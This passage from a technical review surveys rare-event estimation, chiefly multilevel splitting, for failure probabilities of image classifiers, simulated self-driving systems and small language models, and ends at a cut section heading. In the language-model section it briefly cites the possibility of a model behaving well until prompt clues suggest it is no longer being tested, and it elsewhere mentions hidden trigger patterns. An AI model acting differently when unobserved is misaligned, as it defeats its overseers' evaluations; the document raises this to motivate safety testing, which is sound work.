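Increasing the number of moves M tests for different faults than increasing the number of particles N. Raising M corrects poor mixing within the regions the particles have found, but does little for regions the kernel cannot reach. In the one-dimensional example with b = 0.3, an estimate of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ would be stable from M = 20 to M = 2,000 and still be 110 times too low.

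More particles can bring in regions that were too thinly represented at the first level. In the example, going from 100 to 1,000 particles changes the typical estimate by a factor of about a hundred, which is too large a change to be random error. Kanjilal and Bect's standard runs also improved, and were typically off by a factor of 138 with 250 particles and 5 with 4,000. A tenfold increase is more informative than a doubling, but even that can fail, because a region that only 1 in 100,000 inputs come near will probably be missing at 1,000, 2,000 and 10,000 particles.

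### A second score

Comparing estimates from two scores, as Bréhier and Lelièvre suggest, also helps to find missed regions, because each score favours different regions at the early levels. Changing the left-hand term in the example from 3(−x − 4) to −x − 4 leaves the failures the same but puts about 90% of the inputs that pass the first level on the left. Most runs then return about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, which disagrees with the usual estimate from the original score and so reveals the error.

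When two scores give estimates that differ by a large factor, the higher estimate is usually closer to the truth. Missing a failure region lowers the typical estimate, and the failing inputs found by the higher run can be inspected as evidence. Repeating the runs helps rule out an overestimate. For a classifier, a useful second score divides each wrong class's margin by that margin's typical spread over random inputs, so that classes whose logits vary little are not eliminated in the early levels. Two scores built from the same logits may still miss the same failures.

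### Planted failures

The user can also add a failure region of known probability and see whether splitting finds it. For standard normal inputs, the user can do this by choosing a random unit vector v and a steepness a, then replacing the score s(x) with the larger of s(x) and a(v·x − 5). The planted region, where v·x > 5, has probability 2.87 × 10⁻⁷. The estimated failure probability times the share of final particles in the planted region should be close to that number.

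The steepness a determines how hard the test is. In the linear test case with 1,000 particles, a planted region with a = 1 is as visible as the original one, so every run should find it. With a = 2, fewer than one particle on average passes the first level near the planted region, so about 57% of runs have any particles there. With a = 3, only 8% do. Trying several values of a shows how late a region can appear in the scores before the chosen settings miss it.

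Planting a failure region measures how sensitive the procedure is, but it doesn't show which failure regions the network has. A flat-sided region whose score climbs steadily from the centre is also easy to find. Real failures may lie in a small region with no high scores nearby, as with a hidden trigger pattern, and splitting then finds them only by chance.

### Plain sampling where it is affordable

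A modest number of plain samples can reveal a missed region. One way is to use them to check the intermediate levels. When a run of the one-dimensional example misses the left side, its fourth level is near −1.28, and it estimates that 1 in 10,000 inputs exceed that level. The true figure is 2.8 in 10,000 because inputs on the left also exceed it. Among 100,000 plain samples, about 28 would exceed the level, compared with the 10 predicted by the splitting run. The mismatch is visible at a level that inputs exceed far more often than the network fails, and the same samples check every level.

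Plain sampling can also reveal or bound the failures that splitting misses. A million plain runs of the example would produce about 32 failures, while the faulty splitting estimate predicts 0.3. If N plain runs produce no failures, the 3/N bound includes failures in regions that splitting missed. After 10⁸ plain runs without a failure, a splitting estimate of 10⁻⁹ could still be too low, but the true failure probability is at most about 3 × 10⁻⁸ with 95% confidence.

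The third use is to make failures more common, for instance by allowing larger changes to an image, until both methods can measure them. If their estimates agree, that supports the settings. The same settings may still give wrong estimates when failures are rarer, because a region that contributes few of the failures at a large perturbation may account for most of them at a small one.

### How small a probability has been checked

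The table lists the main comparisons of splitting with a reference obtained by another method. Where the reference is plain sampling, the last column gives 100 divided by the number of samples, which is the probability at which the reference has a relative error of about 10%.

| System | Reference | Smallest probability checked |
|---|---|---|
| Two-input problems (Kanjilal and Bect) | 10⁸ plain samples | 10⁻⁶ |
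| CIFAR-100 classifier, DenseNet (Webb and colleagues) | 5 × 10⁶ plain samples | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers (Webb and colleagues) | 5 × 10⁹ plain samples | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Language models with one to four layers (Parulekar and Liu) | 4.3 × 10⁹ random prompts | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Collision detection, six inputs (Webb and colleagues) | 10¹⁰ plain samples | 10⁻⁸ |
| Single linear unit (Tit and colleagues) | exact formula | 10⁻¹² |
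| Small queueing network (Glasserman and colleagues) | exact calculation | 6 × 10⁻¹³ |

For trained networks, the checks reach probabilities of only about 10⁻⁸. Webb and colleagues' comparison of settings on the collision network stopped earlier, at 3 × 10⁻⁷. Parulekar and Liu included target tokens with probabilities down to 10⁻⁹, but at that probability 4.3 billion prompts yield about four hits, so the reference itself is uncertain by nearly half. Checks at smaller probabilities come from systems with one simple route to failure, so they provide little evidence about whether splitting misses failure regions.

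Webb and colleagues went far below this range when they tracked a digit classifier through training to make it more robust. They estimated failure probabilities for 50 test images at three perturbation sizes, with their floor of e⁻²⁵⁰ (about 10⁻¹⁰⁹), and counted an image as probably safe if its estimate reached the floor. That floor is a hundred orders of magnitude below the smallest probability in the table for a trained network.

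Such a small probability is possible for an image. With 784 pixels, a failure region that covers 73% of each pixel's allowed range has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. Plain sampling can never confirm an estimate this small. A verifier can for a few images, by proving that no failure exists, but the one that Webb and colleagues used ran out of memory at the two larger perturbation sizes. The linear test case has an exact answer, and raising its threshold from 5 to about 22.2 gives a failure probability of e⁻²⁵⁰. Running this case would test the code and the kernel at such small probabilities, but only for a single failure region that the score leads straight into.

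## Failure rates of self-driving cars and learned controllers

In simulation, the tester defines the input distribution by choosing what varies from run to run. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) describes each highway drive with 426 numbers. Four set the weather, 18 set the starting positions and speeds of six cars, and the other 404 are weights in the last layer of a neural network that drives five of those cars. The network learned to imitate human drivers, and redrawing these weights changes how the five cars behave.

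Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024), in *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, vary only the sensor errors. They replace the neural network that detects other cars with a statistical model of its errors, because most simulators cannot produce realistic sensor data. They fit this model to 65,500 records from real lidar (laser scanners). At every time step, the model randomly samples which cars the detector misses and how far off it places the others.

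### One score for a whole drive

Norden and colleagues score a drive by its smallest time to collision with any other car at any moment. Time to collision is how long two cars would take to touch if both kept their current velocity. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, 15 metres behind one travelling at 10, has a time to collision of 1.5 seconds. Reversing the sign gives a score that rises as a crash gets closer.

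Unlike distance, time to collision accounts for speed, but it ignores braking. It is also infinite when no car is on a collision course, so in sparse traffic most of the starting particles could have the same score.

Norden and colleagues fix all 426 numbers before the drive starts, so they use static splitting, whose kernel changes the numbers and simulates the whole drive again. Innes and Ramamoorthy draw new sensor errors at every step, so they can use trajectory splitting and simulate only the rest of the drive from the point of the split.

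Restarting takes less computing per copy, but the kernel needs only one score per finished drive, so a manufacturer can keep its software secret. The kernel requires that the same 426 numbers always give the same score, or the level check becomes unreliable.

### OpenPilot on a simulated highway

Norden and colleagues tested OpenPilot, Comma AI's open-source driver-assistance system, which had driven more than 10 million miles by 2019. They connected it to the open-source simulator CARLA and forced OpenPilot's control modules to run one after another, because the order in which its modules exchange messages normally varies.

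Each drive lasted at most 10 seconds, and failure meant a time to collision below 0.1 seconds, so some very near misses counted as failures. The researchers ran adaptive splitting seven times with 450 particles and compared it with plain sampling using the same number of simulations. Their version moves only the particles that replace discarded ones.

Splitting reduced the variance by up to a factor of 10 at the failure threshold, where about one drive in 10,000 fails. Plain sampling was better for events more common than one in 1,000. The reference failure probability came from about 160,000 plain simulations, which contain roughly 16 failures, so it has an error of about 25%. The variance was measured from seven runs and is uncertain by more than half its value, so the true reduction could well be a factor of 5 or 20.

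Norden and colleagues further reduced the simulation needed by adding a second stage, in which they trained a normalizing flow on the failures that splitting had found. A normalizing flow is a neural network that turns random normal numbers into new samples through invertible steps, so the probability density of each sample is known exactly. They drew new drives from the flow and corrected them with importance weights. The variance was about 100 times lower than with plain sampling, even when plain sampling was also given the simulations used for splitting.

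The flow will rarely produce drives in a failure region that splitting has missed, so the second stage does not correct such a miss.

The failures fell into four groups, formed by combining sun or rain with low or high relative speed. In one crash, direct sunlight blinded the camera. The vision network correctly gave the position of the car ahead a large uncertainty, but the planning software used that uncertainty poorly and accelerated into the car. Testing either module alone would not have revealed this failure.

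### Neural bridge sampling

In *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020) replaced the hard levels of splitting with the penalty V, weighted by a rising β. Tit and colleagues later used the same penalty for image classifiers. The kernel is a Hamiltonian move, which for normal inputs is exactly the Crank–Nicolson move at β = 0.

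The second change concerns how to estimate the ratio Z(β′)/Z(β), where Z(β) is the average of e^(−βV) over the input distribution. Tit and colleagues average the weights e^(−δV) over the old particles, with δ = β′ − β. Bridge sampling uses both populations:

Z(β′)/Z(β) = (average of e^(−δV/2) over the old particles) / (average of e^(δV/2) over the new particles).

The numerator estimates Z(β + δ/2)/Z(β) and the denominator estimates Z(β + δ/2)/Z(β′), so the halfway term cancels. Suppose half the old particles have V = 0 and half have V = 2, and δ = 0.5. The numerator is 0.803. In the new distribution, 73% of particles have V = 0, so the denominator is 1.174. The ratio is 0.684, the same as the direct average of 1 and e⁻¹. With finite samples, the bridge estimate is accurate when the two populations overlap well.

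The third change improves both the overlap and the mixing. At each stage, the method trains a normalizing flow to map the current particles to an approximately standard normal distribution, and the kernel moves them in the mapped space. A thin, curved failure region becomes rounder in that space and easier to explore.

#### Comparison with splitting

Sinha and colleagues compared the methods on six problems, with 71,000 to 111,000 simulations per run and ten runs each:

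- In MountainCar, a small network drives a car out of a valley. Earlier researchers had formally proved that it succeeds from a range of positions at zero starting velocity, and the test adds a small random velocity.
- Two rocket designs have to land within 15 metres of a target in wind described by 100 random numbers.
- Two racing agents steer from camera images on random tracks described by 24 numbers. Failure means a reward of 150 or less, compared with an average of about 900.

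The sixth problem is a simple formula with two inputs. The table gives relative errors, converted from the reported mean squared errors. The errors in the plain sampling column are calculated by formula for the same number of simulations.

| System | Failure probability | Plain sampling | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-input formula | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 158% | 13% | 7% |
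| MountainCar | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 79% | 74% | 31% |
| Rocket 1 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 69% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket 2 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 24% | 12% | 9% |
| Racing, attention agent | about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 66% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing, world-model agent | about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 102% | 90% | 35% |

Sinha and colleagues report that splitting did worse than plain sampling on MountainCar. But their ten plain-sampling runs had an error of 49%, well below the 79% the formula gives, so those runs were probably lucky. Splitting and plain sampling were about equally good on this problem.

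With perfect draws, the splitting settings would give an error of 11–12% on all six problems. Splitting came close to this on the two-input formula and Rocket 2, but its errors on MountainCar and the racing agents were six to nine times larger. MountainCar has only two random inputs, so its larger error comes from its thin, sharply curved failure region, where a standard kernel mixes badly.

The splitting settings were also weak. Sinha and colleagues say they followed Webb and colleagues, but they discarded a tenth of the particles at each level instead of nine tenths. They also used only ten moves for each replacement, while Webb and colleagues used hundreds or thousands for every particle. More moves might have helped on the hard problems, although the fixed budget would have allowed fewer particles.

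The comparison also counts a simulation that returns both the score and its gradient as one simulation. If computing the gradient doubled the computing time, splitting would match neural bridge sampling on Rocket 2 but still do worse on the other five. This issue does not arise for the racing agents, because their simulator provides no gradients. Sinha and colleagues instead fitted a statistical model to the scores and used its gradient.

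Neural bridge sampling also finishes sooner. Each racing simulation lasts up to a minute. For the world-model agent, splitting went through about 110 levels of ten sequential moves, which take about 18 hours even with unlimited machines. Neural bridge sampling needed ten stages of about ten sequential simulations, which take under two hours. Keeping a tenth of the particles at each level would have made splitting faster too.

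The racing results also show why the rate of rare failures needs to be estimated separately from average reward. The two agents had average rewards of 903 and 899, but the attention agent failed more than twice as often. The reference probabilities come from two million plain simulations, which gave only about 50 failures for the attention agent and 19 for the other.

### Traffic rules as scores

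Many traffic rules involve more than a collision. A car may have to keep its distance except just after another car cuts in. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for such rules, and it comes with a number called the robustness, which is positive when a drive satisfies the rule and negative when it violates it. The calculation goes as follows:

1. A basic condition such as "the gap is at least 20 metres" has a robustness equal to its margin. A gap of 27 metres gives 7.
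2. "Not" reverses the sign.
3. "A and B" takes the smaller of the two values, and "A or B" the larger.
4. "Always" takes the smallest value over time, and "eventually" the largest.

A rule of the form "if A, then B" means "not A, or B", so its robustness is the larger of B's robustness and the negative of A's. Splitting uses the negative of the rule's robustness as its score, and a failure occurs when the score reaches 0.

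Innes and Ramamoorthy need this score for unfinished drives, so they take each minimum or maximum only over the time steps simulated so far. If the margin in a distance rule is 12, 7, 3 and 5 metres at four successive steps, the running robustness is 12, 7, 3 and 3, and the score is −12, −7, −3 and −3. The drive first passes a level at −5 at the third step, and copies restart from there with new sensor errors.

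This works well for "always" rules, because the score of an unfinished drive can only rise. It works less well for "eventually" rules, because the score can fall later. For example, if a car has to return to its lane within ten seconds, a drive counts as a violation after two seconds if the car has not yet returned, even though it still has time to do so.

The method keeps the intermediate results of the score calculation and updates them with each new step, and a restarted copy inherits the stored values up to the restart. These are the "reusable monitors" of the paper's title. For a simple "always" rule over 40 steps, this takes 40 evaluations of the margin, while computing the score from scratch at every step would take 1 + 2 + … + 40 = 820.

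#### A lane change with faulty detection

The test was a four-second lane change in the simulator CommonRoad. A car travelling at 20 metres per second had to avoid a stationary obstacle while two slower vehicles moved into its path. The system includes the model of detection errors, a filter that tracks the other vehicles, and a controller that plans the car's path. The splitting runs used 250 particles and discarded 25 at each level.

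| Traffic rule | 100,000 plain simulations | Splitting | 250 plain simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 9.1 × 10⁻³ | 8.8 × 10⁻³ | 1.2 × 10⁻² |
| Do not brake unnecessarily | 2.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.5 × 10⁻³ | 0 |
| Do not hold up traffic | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 4.7 × 10⁻³ | 0 |
| Do not drive faster than traffic on the left | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0 |

Splitting's estimates were close to the reference for the first three rules but seven times too high for the rarest. The reference for the rarest rule is based on about five violations, so it is uncertain by nearly half, which is far too little to explain the gap. Innes and Ramamoorthy give a margin of ±1.8 × 10⁻³ on splitting's estimate for this rule. That margin is five times the average of the five estimates, so it can't be their standard deviation, which is at most 2.2 times the average when no estimate is negative. Whatever the margin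 measures, splitting's estimate is very uncertain.

The simulation budgets were also unequal. Reaching a probability of 3.6 × 10⁻³ while keeping 90% of the particles takes about 53 levels, or roughly 1,600 simulations including the first 250, though the restarted ones are shorter. Plain sampling with 1,600 simulations would have an error of about 42% for that rule, which is smaller than the reported margin of ±72% on the splitting estimate. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that the methods still need to be compared using equal computation. Splitting is unlikely to save much computation at these probabilities, and its estimate was worst for the rarest rule, where it could help most.

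They also tried importance sampling, including a version in which a neural network learns which detection errors lead to violations. Its estimates were far too low, at 10⁻¹⁷ or below for two of the rules. Importance weights multiply over the 40 time steps, so a weight of 0.8 at every step would give a whole drive a weight of about 10⁻⁴. As training went on, the learned version found more violations but its estimate fell, which suggests that it concentrated on a few very unlikely ones.

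For the rarest rule, many splitting runs ended because all the particles had the same score. Ties are likely with this score, since every copy restarted at the third step in the example above scores −3 unless its margin later drops below 3 metres. Innes and Ramamoorthy found that runs ended this way most often when they discarded too few or too many particles per level, so this number needs testing for each rule.

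### Applications since 2025

A score based on time to collision cannot distinguish a light bump from a fatal crash, since it is zero in both. In *Efficient Injury Risk Assessment for Automated Driving Systems Using Subset Simulation*, Gyllenhammar and colleagues (2025) use a score based on the brake threat number, which compares the braking needed to avoid a collision with the braking available. If the cars collide, the score also depends on the collision speed, so one run can estimate the probabilities of several injury levels. They tested this on a simulated cruise control with emergency braking, with other cars cutting in ahead.

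Splitting is still a small part of driving research. In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) worked with 21 practitioners at a large carmaker to review 17 studies on testing end-to-end driving systems. Sixteen of the studies generate dangerous scenarios, and one of these, by Ji and colleagues (2025), uses subset simulation with an adaptive Markov chain on real car-following data. The practitioners said similar methods were already in use but were limited in scenarios with many variables. Gyllenhammar and colleagues note that many methods for finding critical scenarios do not estimate a failure probability.

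Some recent work on robots and drones uses importance sampling instead. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) estimates that the four-legged Go2 robot fails in about 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ of simulated trials, or once in 2,800. At this rate, 50 trials with the physical robot would produce 0.018 failures on average. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses weighted samples to bound the probability that a braking car or a quadrotor drone fails from a set of starting states.

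*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) provides a much larger reference for rare crashes, using plain simulations of a car with noisy sensors crossing an intersection with another vehicle. In the rarest of four scenarios, 707 million simulations produced 1,028 failures, a rate of 1.45 × 10⁻⁶ with an error of about 3%. Simulating all four scenarios took three weeks on a computer cluster. According to the companion paper *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025), a simple car-following rule controls the car, so the simulations test estimation methods more than learned driving.

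The researchers used these failures to check a diffusion model that generates new failures. The same data could also be used to test splitting on a driving problem whose failure probability is ten times lower than those of Sinha and colleagues' rockets and racing cars. If 20 moves per level made the particles independent, splitting would need about 500,000 simulations for a 10% error, compared with 69 million for plain sampling.

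The need for efficient sampling grows as tests use more of the real system. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) recommends importance sampling or splitting when the simulation runs the car's actual software, because millions of such runs take too long even on a large cluster.

### From the simulator to the road

Norden and colleagues convert their failure rate to one per 1,250 simulated miles. A car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 200 metres in a 10-second drive, so 10,000 drives cover 2,000 kilometres, or about 1,250 miles. Simulated miles differ from real ones in several ways.

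The weather is one of them. Under their input distribution, rain falls in 42% of drives, always with an intensity of at least 70 out of 100 in CARLA. Suppose two thirds of the failures happened in rain. If it rained in 5% of real drives, the rate would drop to about one in 2,000 miles. A tester can make this correction without new simulations, since the weather of each drive is known. Errors in how the simulated drivers behave are harder to correct, because nobody knows the true distribution.

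CARLA also had no radar model, and Norden and colleagues say that a car with radar might have avoided some of the crashes. The simulation had no human driver to take over either. At the estimated rate of one failure per 1,250 miles, OpenPilot would have failed about 8,000 times in its first 10 million miles if no human had intervened. Comma AI had claimed one human takeover per hour, or about one every 45 miles at this speed, so drivers may have prevented most of these failures. Road records therefore neither confirm nor refute the estimate.

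Splitting reduces only the sampling error. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises studies that report failure rates without evidence that they reflect real-world outcomes, and Sinha and colleagues warn that a gap between the simulated and real distributions could lead to overconfidence. Innes and Ramamoorthy's estimates depend on a fitted model of detection errors and on simulated traffic that does not react to the car.

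A simulator is better suited to comparing two versions of the same software under identical conditions, because some of its errors affect both versions alike. It also produces specific failures that engineers can examine and try to reproduce on a test track. The crash in direct sunlight pointed to a fault in how OpenPilot's planner handles uncertainty, and Norden and colleagues could trace that fault in the code without knowing how often blinding sun occurs. In Song and colleagues' survey, five practitioners rated how to validate a simulator and manage its gap from reality at 4.2 out of 5 for importance and urgency; the top score was 4.4.

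## Rare outputs of language models over random prompts

A kernel can change the real-valued inputs of a driving simulator by any amount, however small. A language model's input is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so the smallest possible change is one whole token.

This section covers the case where the prompt is random and the model is deterministic. The tester draws a prompt X from a stated distribution, and the model M outputs whichever token has the highest logit, a rule known as greedy decoding. For a target token t, the failure probability is

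p = P(M(X) = t).

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give two reasons for estimating such probabilities. A deployed model may process far more inputs than it saw in training, so an output that never appeared in training can still appear in use. A model might also behave well until clues in the prompt suggest that it is no longer under test. If the input distribution were broad enough to include such clues, even with a tiny probability, the model's failure probability would be positive.

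### Why tokens obstruct splitting

A valid kernel for prompts is easy to write if the distribution draws each token independently. Each move picks a random position, draws a new token for it from that position's distribution, and keeps the change if the new prompt still passes the level. The Metropolis-Hastings ratio is always 1, as with the Crank–Nicolson move, so only the level check can reject a candidate.

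This kernel has no step size to reduce. If the chain rejects too many Crank–Nicolson candidates, the user can lower b to make smaller changes to the input, which change the score less. With tokens, the smallest move replaces one token, and if the output depends strongly on that token, the score may fall far below the level. Late in a run, the chain may accept almost no swaps except those that leave the score unchanged.

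The score can also be flat. Suppose each token is uniform over 1,000 possibilities, and the model outputs t only when the last two tokens are one particular pair, so that p = 10⁻⁶. If neither token raises t's logit without the other, all other prompts score about the same, so no level can guide the particles towards the pair and splitting does no better than plain sampling. If each token raises the logit by itself, there is one useful level, which about 1 prompt in 500 reaches. Of those, about 1 in 2,000 has the full pair. Both fractions are far below the usual survival fraction of 0.1, and there are no intermediate levels to raise them.

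### A benchmark with known answers

Wu and Hilton tested estimators on three small transformers, which have one, two and four layers and share a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. They used eight input distributions, with prompts of 21 to 34 tokens. One distribution produces random hexadecimal strings, another produces Python code tokens that end in a colon, and others produce English or Spanish words.

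The measured probabilities come from running each model on 2³² random prompts (about 4.3 billion) from each distribution and counting how often each token had the highest logit. For each model and distribution, 256 target tokens were then chosen at random from those with a measured probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The hexadecimal strings gave only 159 such tokens in the two-layer model and 135 in the four-layer model, so all of them were used.

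The reference values near 10⁻⁹ rest on only a few hits. They tend to be too high because a token is included only if it appeared at least five times, and some rarer tokens did so by luck.

Each estimator could use about 65,000 model runs per token. Plain sampling with that budget has less than a 1% chance of seeing a token with probability 10⁻⁷. Wu and Hilton compared four estimators, none of which uses splitting:

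- *Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling* (ITGIS) uses gradients to measure how much each possible token at each position raises the target's logit on average. It then draws prompts in which the helpful tokens are more common and corrects with importance weights. The tokens remain independent of one another.
- *Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling* (MHIS) draws whole prompts with probability proportional to f(x)e^(M_t(x)/T), where f is the input distribution, M_t is the target's logit and T is a tuning constant. A Markov chain swaps one token at a time and uses the gradient to propose replacements that are likely to raise the logit.
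- *Quadratic Logit Decomposition* (QLD) records the model's activations, its internal numbers, just before the output layer for n = 65,536 random prompts. It splits each activation vector into a part along one direction that matters for the target and a remainder. Pairing every first part with every remainder gives n² artificial vectors, about 4.3 billion, and the estimate is the share that would produce the target.
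- *Gaussian Logit Difference* (GLD) fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit.

QLD gains most when the two parts contribute equally to the output, in which case about 1/√p samples are enough. If only one part matters, pairing them gains nothing. QLD also assumes that the two parts are independent. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, its accuracy stopped improving before it matched the importance samplers, so this assumption was the main source of error.

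The methods often returned zero, which has no logarithm, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted formula, ap̂ᶜ + b, where p̂ is the original estimate. The table shows the typical factor by which the adjusted estimates were off, calculated from their squared errors on a log scale. The constant is the single best guess for all tokens.

| Layers | Constant | GLD | QLD | ITGIS | MHIS |
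|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 11 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 14 | 12 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 14 | 12 | 9 | 7 | 5 |

The importance samplers did best. ITGIS got worse as the models grew, which Wu and Hilton attribute to larger models responding more to combinations of tokens. MHIS can account for these combinations because it scores the whole prompt.

Both importance samplers have to find a prompt that produces the target. Wu and Hilton point out that this is sometimes infeasible even when the probability is easy to estimate. If a model computed a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody could find an input with a given output, but treating the output as random would give the right probability. Splitting on tokens would fail there too, because a prompt's score would not indicate how close it is to one that produces the target.

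### Splitting on the model's activations

In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu published a form of splitting that moves activations instead of prompts. Their method, GA-AMLS (Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting), uses the 512 activations that the model computes just before its final normalisation and output layer. These are real numbers, so small steps are possible. For each model and distribution, the method first prepares the activation space:

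1. Run the model on 65,536 random prompts and record the activation vector a for each. The same recordings serve every target token.
2. Whiten the activations by writing a = uAᵀ + μ, where μ is their mean and AAᵀ is their covariance matrix. The coordinates of u are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Without this step, a few activations vary far more than the rest, and no single step size suits them all.
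3. Choose a prior, a formula for the distribution of u. It treats the coordinates as independent, each with a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than the normal.

It then runs splitting for each target token:

1. Start 2,000 particles at recorded activations. The score is the target's logit minus the highest other logit, and failure is a score of zero.
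2. Set the level so that 40% of the particles pass, multiply the estimate by that share, and copy the survivors back up to 2,000.
3. Move each particle with 900 Langevin steps that follow the prior above the current level. The first 126 steps adjust the step size towards 57% acceptance, and it then stays fixed.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the level reaches zero.

The Langevin step uses the gradient of the prior, −6u/(5 + u²) for each coordinate, so it needs no backward pass through the network. At u = 6 this gradient pulls the coordinate towards the centre with a strength of about 0.9, compared with 6 for a normal distribution, so extreme activations can persist. In tuning runs, a random-walk kernel with twice as many steps had about twice the loss.

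Estimating a token probability of 10⁻⁹ takes 23 levels, or about 41 million score evaluations. Each evaluation computes only the final normalisation and the logits. In the two-layer model, one estimate took about 400 seconds, compared with 72 for ITGIS, 132 for MHIS and just over one for QLD.

### How the loss function changes the ranking

For tiny probabilities, a useful loss has to depend on the ratio between the estimate p̂ and the true value p, because an estimate a thousand times too high still has a negligible absolute error. Wu and Hilton chose the Itakura–Saito loss, p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1. Someone who is unsure of p minimises the expected loss by reporting the average of the plausible values, so the loss rewards honest estimates. Squared error on a log scale rewards reporting their geometric mean, which is lower.

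The Itakura–Saito loss is infinite when p̂ is zero, and Wu and Hilton's fitted adjustment avoids this only by using the true probabilities, which a real user does not have. Parulekar and Liu instead propose a family of losses that remain finite at zero:

loss = p^(α−2) × ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from p to p̂.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite, and α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. When ε = 0, setting α = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss. Setting α = 1.5 instead gives a loss of 2√m + 2/√m − 4 for an estimate that is too high or too low by a factor of m.

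| Estimate | Squared log error | α = 2 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 5.3 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| 10 times too low | 5.3 | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 times too high | 48 | 5.9 | 59 |
| 1,000 times too low | 48 | 992 | 59 |

At α = 2, an estimate that is 1,000 times too high costs less than one that is 10 times too low. This favours QLD, whose estimates tend to be too high, especially for the rarest tokens. GA-AMLS is less biased, but some of its estimates are far too low. Parulekar and Liu ran the four methods on the benchmark without the fitted adjustment, after correcting a bug in QLD's public code, and found these average losses:

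| Layers | α | ITGIS | MHIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 225 | 456 | 67 | 17 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 443 | 453 | 54 | 51 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 707 | 380 | 47 | 28 |
| 1 | 2 | 84,000 | 312,000 | 8 | 670 |
| 2 | 2 | 338,000 | 285,000 | 2,000 | 20,500 |
| 4 | 2 | 538,000 | 279,000 | 860 | 4,500 |

The importance samplers went from best to worst because they often found no prompt that produces the target and so returned zero. An estimate of zero has about the same loss as an estimate equal to ε, which was 3.5 × 10⁻¹² at α = 1.5. That loss is about 30 for a token with probability 10⁻⁹ and about 3,400 for one with probability 10⁻⁵. The importance samplers' losses therefore depend heavily on ε, but the order of QLD and GA-AMLS hardly changed when Parulekar and Liu varied ε over four orders of magnitude.

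The near-tie at two layers comes from the hexadecimal strings, where GA-AMLS had a loss of 273. Over the other seven distributions, it averaged 19, compared with 52 for QLD. GA-AMLS does best on the rarest tokens. For those that appeared 5 to 19 times in the reference run, its average loss at α = 1.5 was about 18 in all three models, while QLD's was between 95 and 139. For tokens with probabilities above about 5 × 10⁻⁷, QLD was better in the two larger models.

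None of these losses is low in absolute terms. The true probabilities all lie between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, so a constant guess of 10⁻⁷ is never off by more than a factor of 100. At α = 1.5 its loss would be at most 16.2, lower than every average in the table for that α. Wu and Hilton included a constant guess as a baseline, but Parulekar and Liu did not. A real user would not know the range in advance, and a minority of very bad estimates may account for much of GA-AMLS's average. Even so, the results do not yet show that the method's estimates are more useful than knowing the rough range.

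### A probability under a fitted distribution

GA-AMLS estimates how often an activation vector drawn from the prior would produce the target. This equals the probability over random prompts only if the prior matches the joint distribution of real activations, including far out in the tails.

Random error is a smaller problem than the differences in error between tokens. With perfect draws, 2,000 particles would give an error of about 13% on a probability of 10⁻⁹. When Parulekar and Liu ran the estimate five times for each of 264 tokens, the typical spread for one token was at most about 26% in any setting. But the errors varied between tokens by a factor of 5 in the best setting and over 1,000 in the worst, partly because 24 of the tokens were included because their probabilities had been badly underestimated before.

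They tested how much the prior matters on 12 tokens from each of three input distributions in the two-layer model, counting the estimates that were at least 1,000 times too low. On the hexadecimal strings, 92% of tokens had such estimates with a normal prior. With a Student-t prior, the share was 50% at ten degrees of freedom, 8% at the standard five, and zero at three. The shape of the tail matters because a coordinate exceeds 6 about once in a billion draws under a normal distribution and about once in 1,100 under the standard prior. The choice of prior mattered much less on the other two input distributions.

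A prior under which all the coordinates tend to be extreme together also removed the remaining failures on the hexadecimal strings. This is weak evidence for the change, because 8% of the 12 tokens is a single token.

The standard prior is also wider than the distribution of activations. It is a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom and scale 1, which has a variance of 5/3, while the recorded activations have a variance of 1 after whitening. The particles start at real activations and the kernel then spreads them out, which could raise some estimates.

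Parulekar and Liu argue that poor mixing is not the main cause of the errors. Acceptance rates were close to the target, and the score lost most of its correlation within 9 to 13 of the 900 steps. But a score can decorrelate much faster than the particle itself, so these results do not establish that the 512 coordinates had mixed.

Unlike splitting on inputs, GA-AMLS does not return failing prompts. An activation vector that produces the target may not correspond to any token sequence, so a positive estimate does not prove that the model can produce the output. The benchmark cannot be used to measure how often this happens, because it includes only tokens that appeared in the reference run. All the tests used single-token outputs, independent prompt tokens and models with at most four layers. Parulekar and Liu warn that the results may not hold for larger models.

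### Splitting on a continuous version of the prompt

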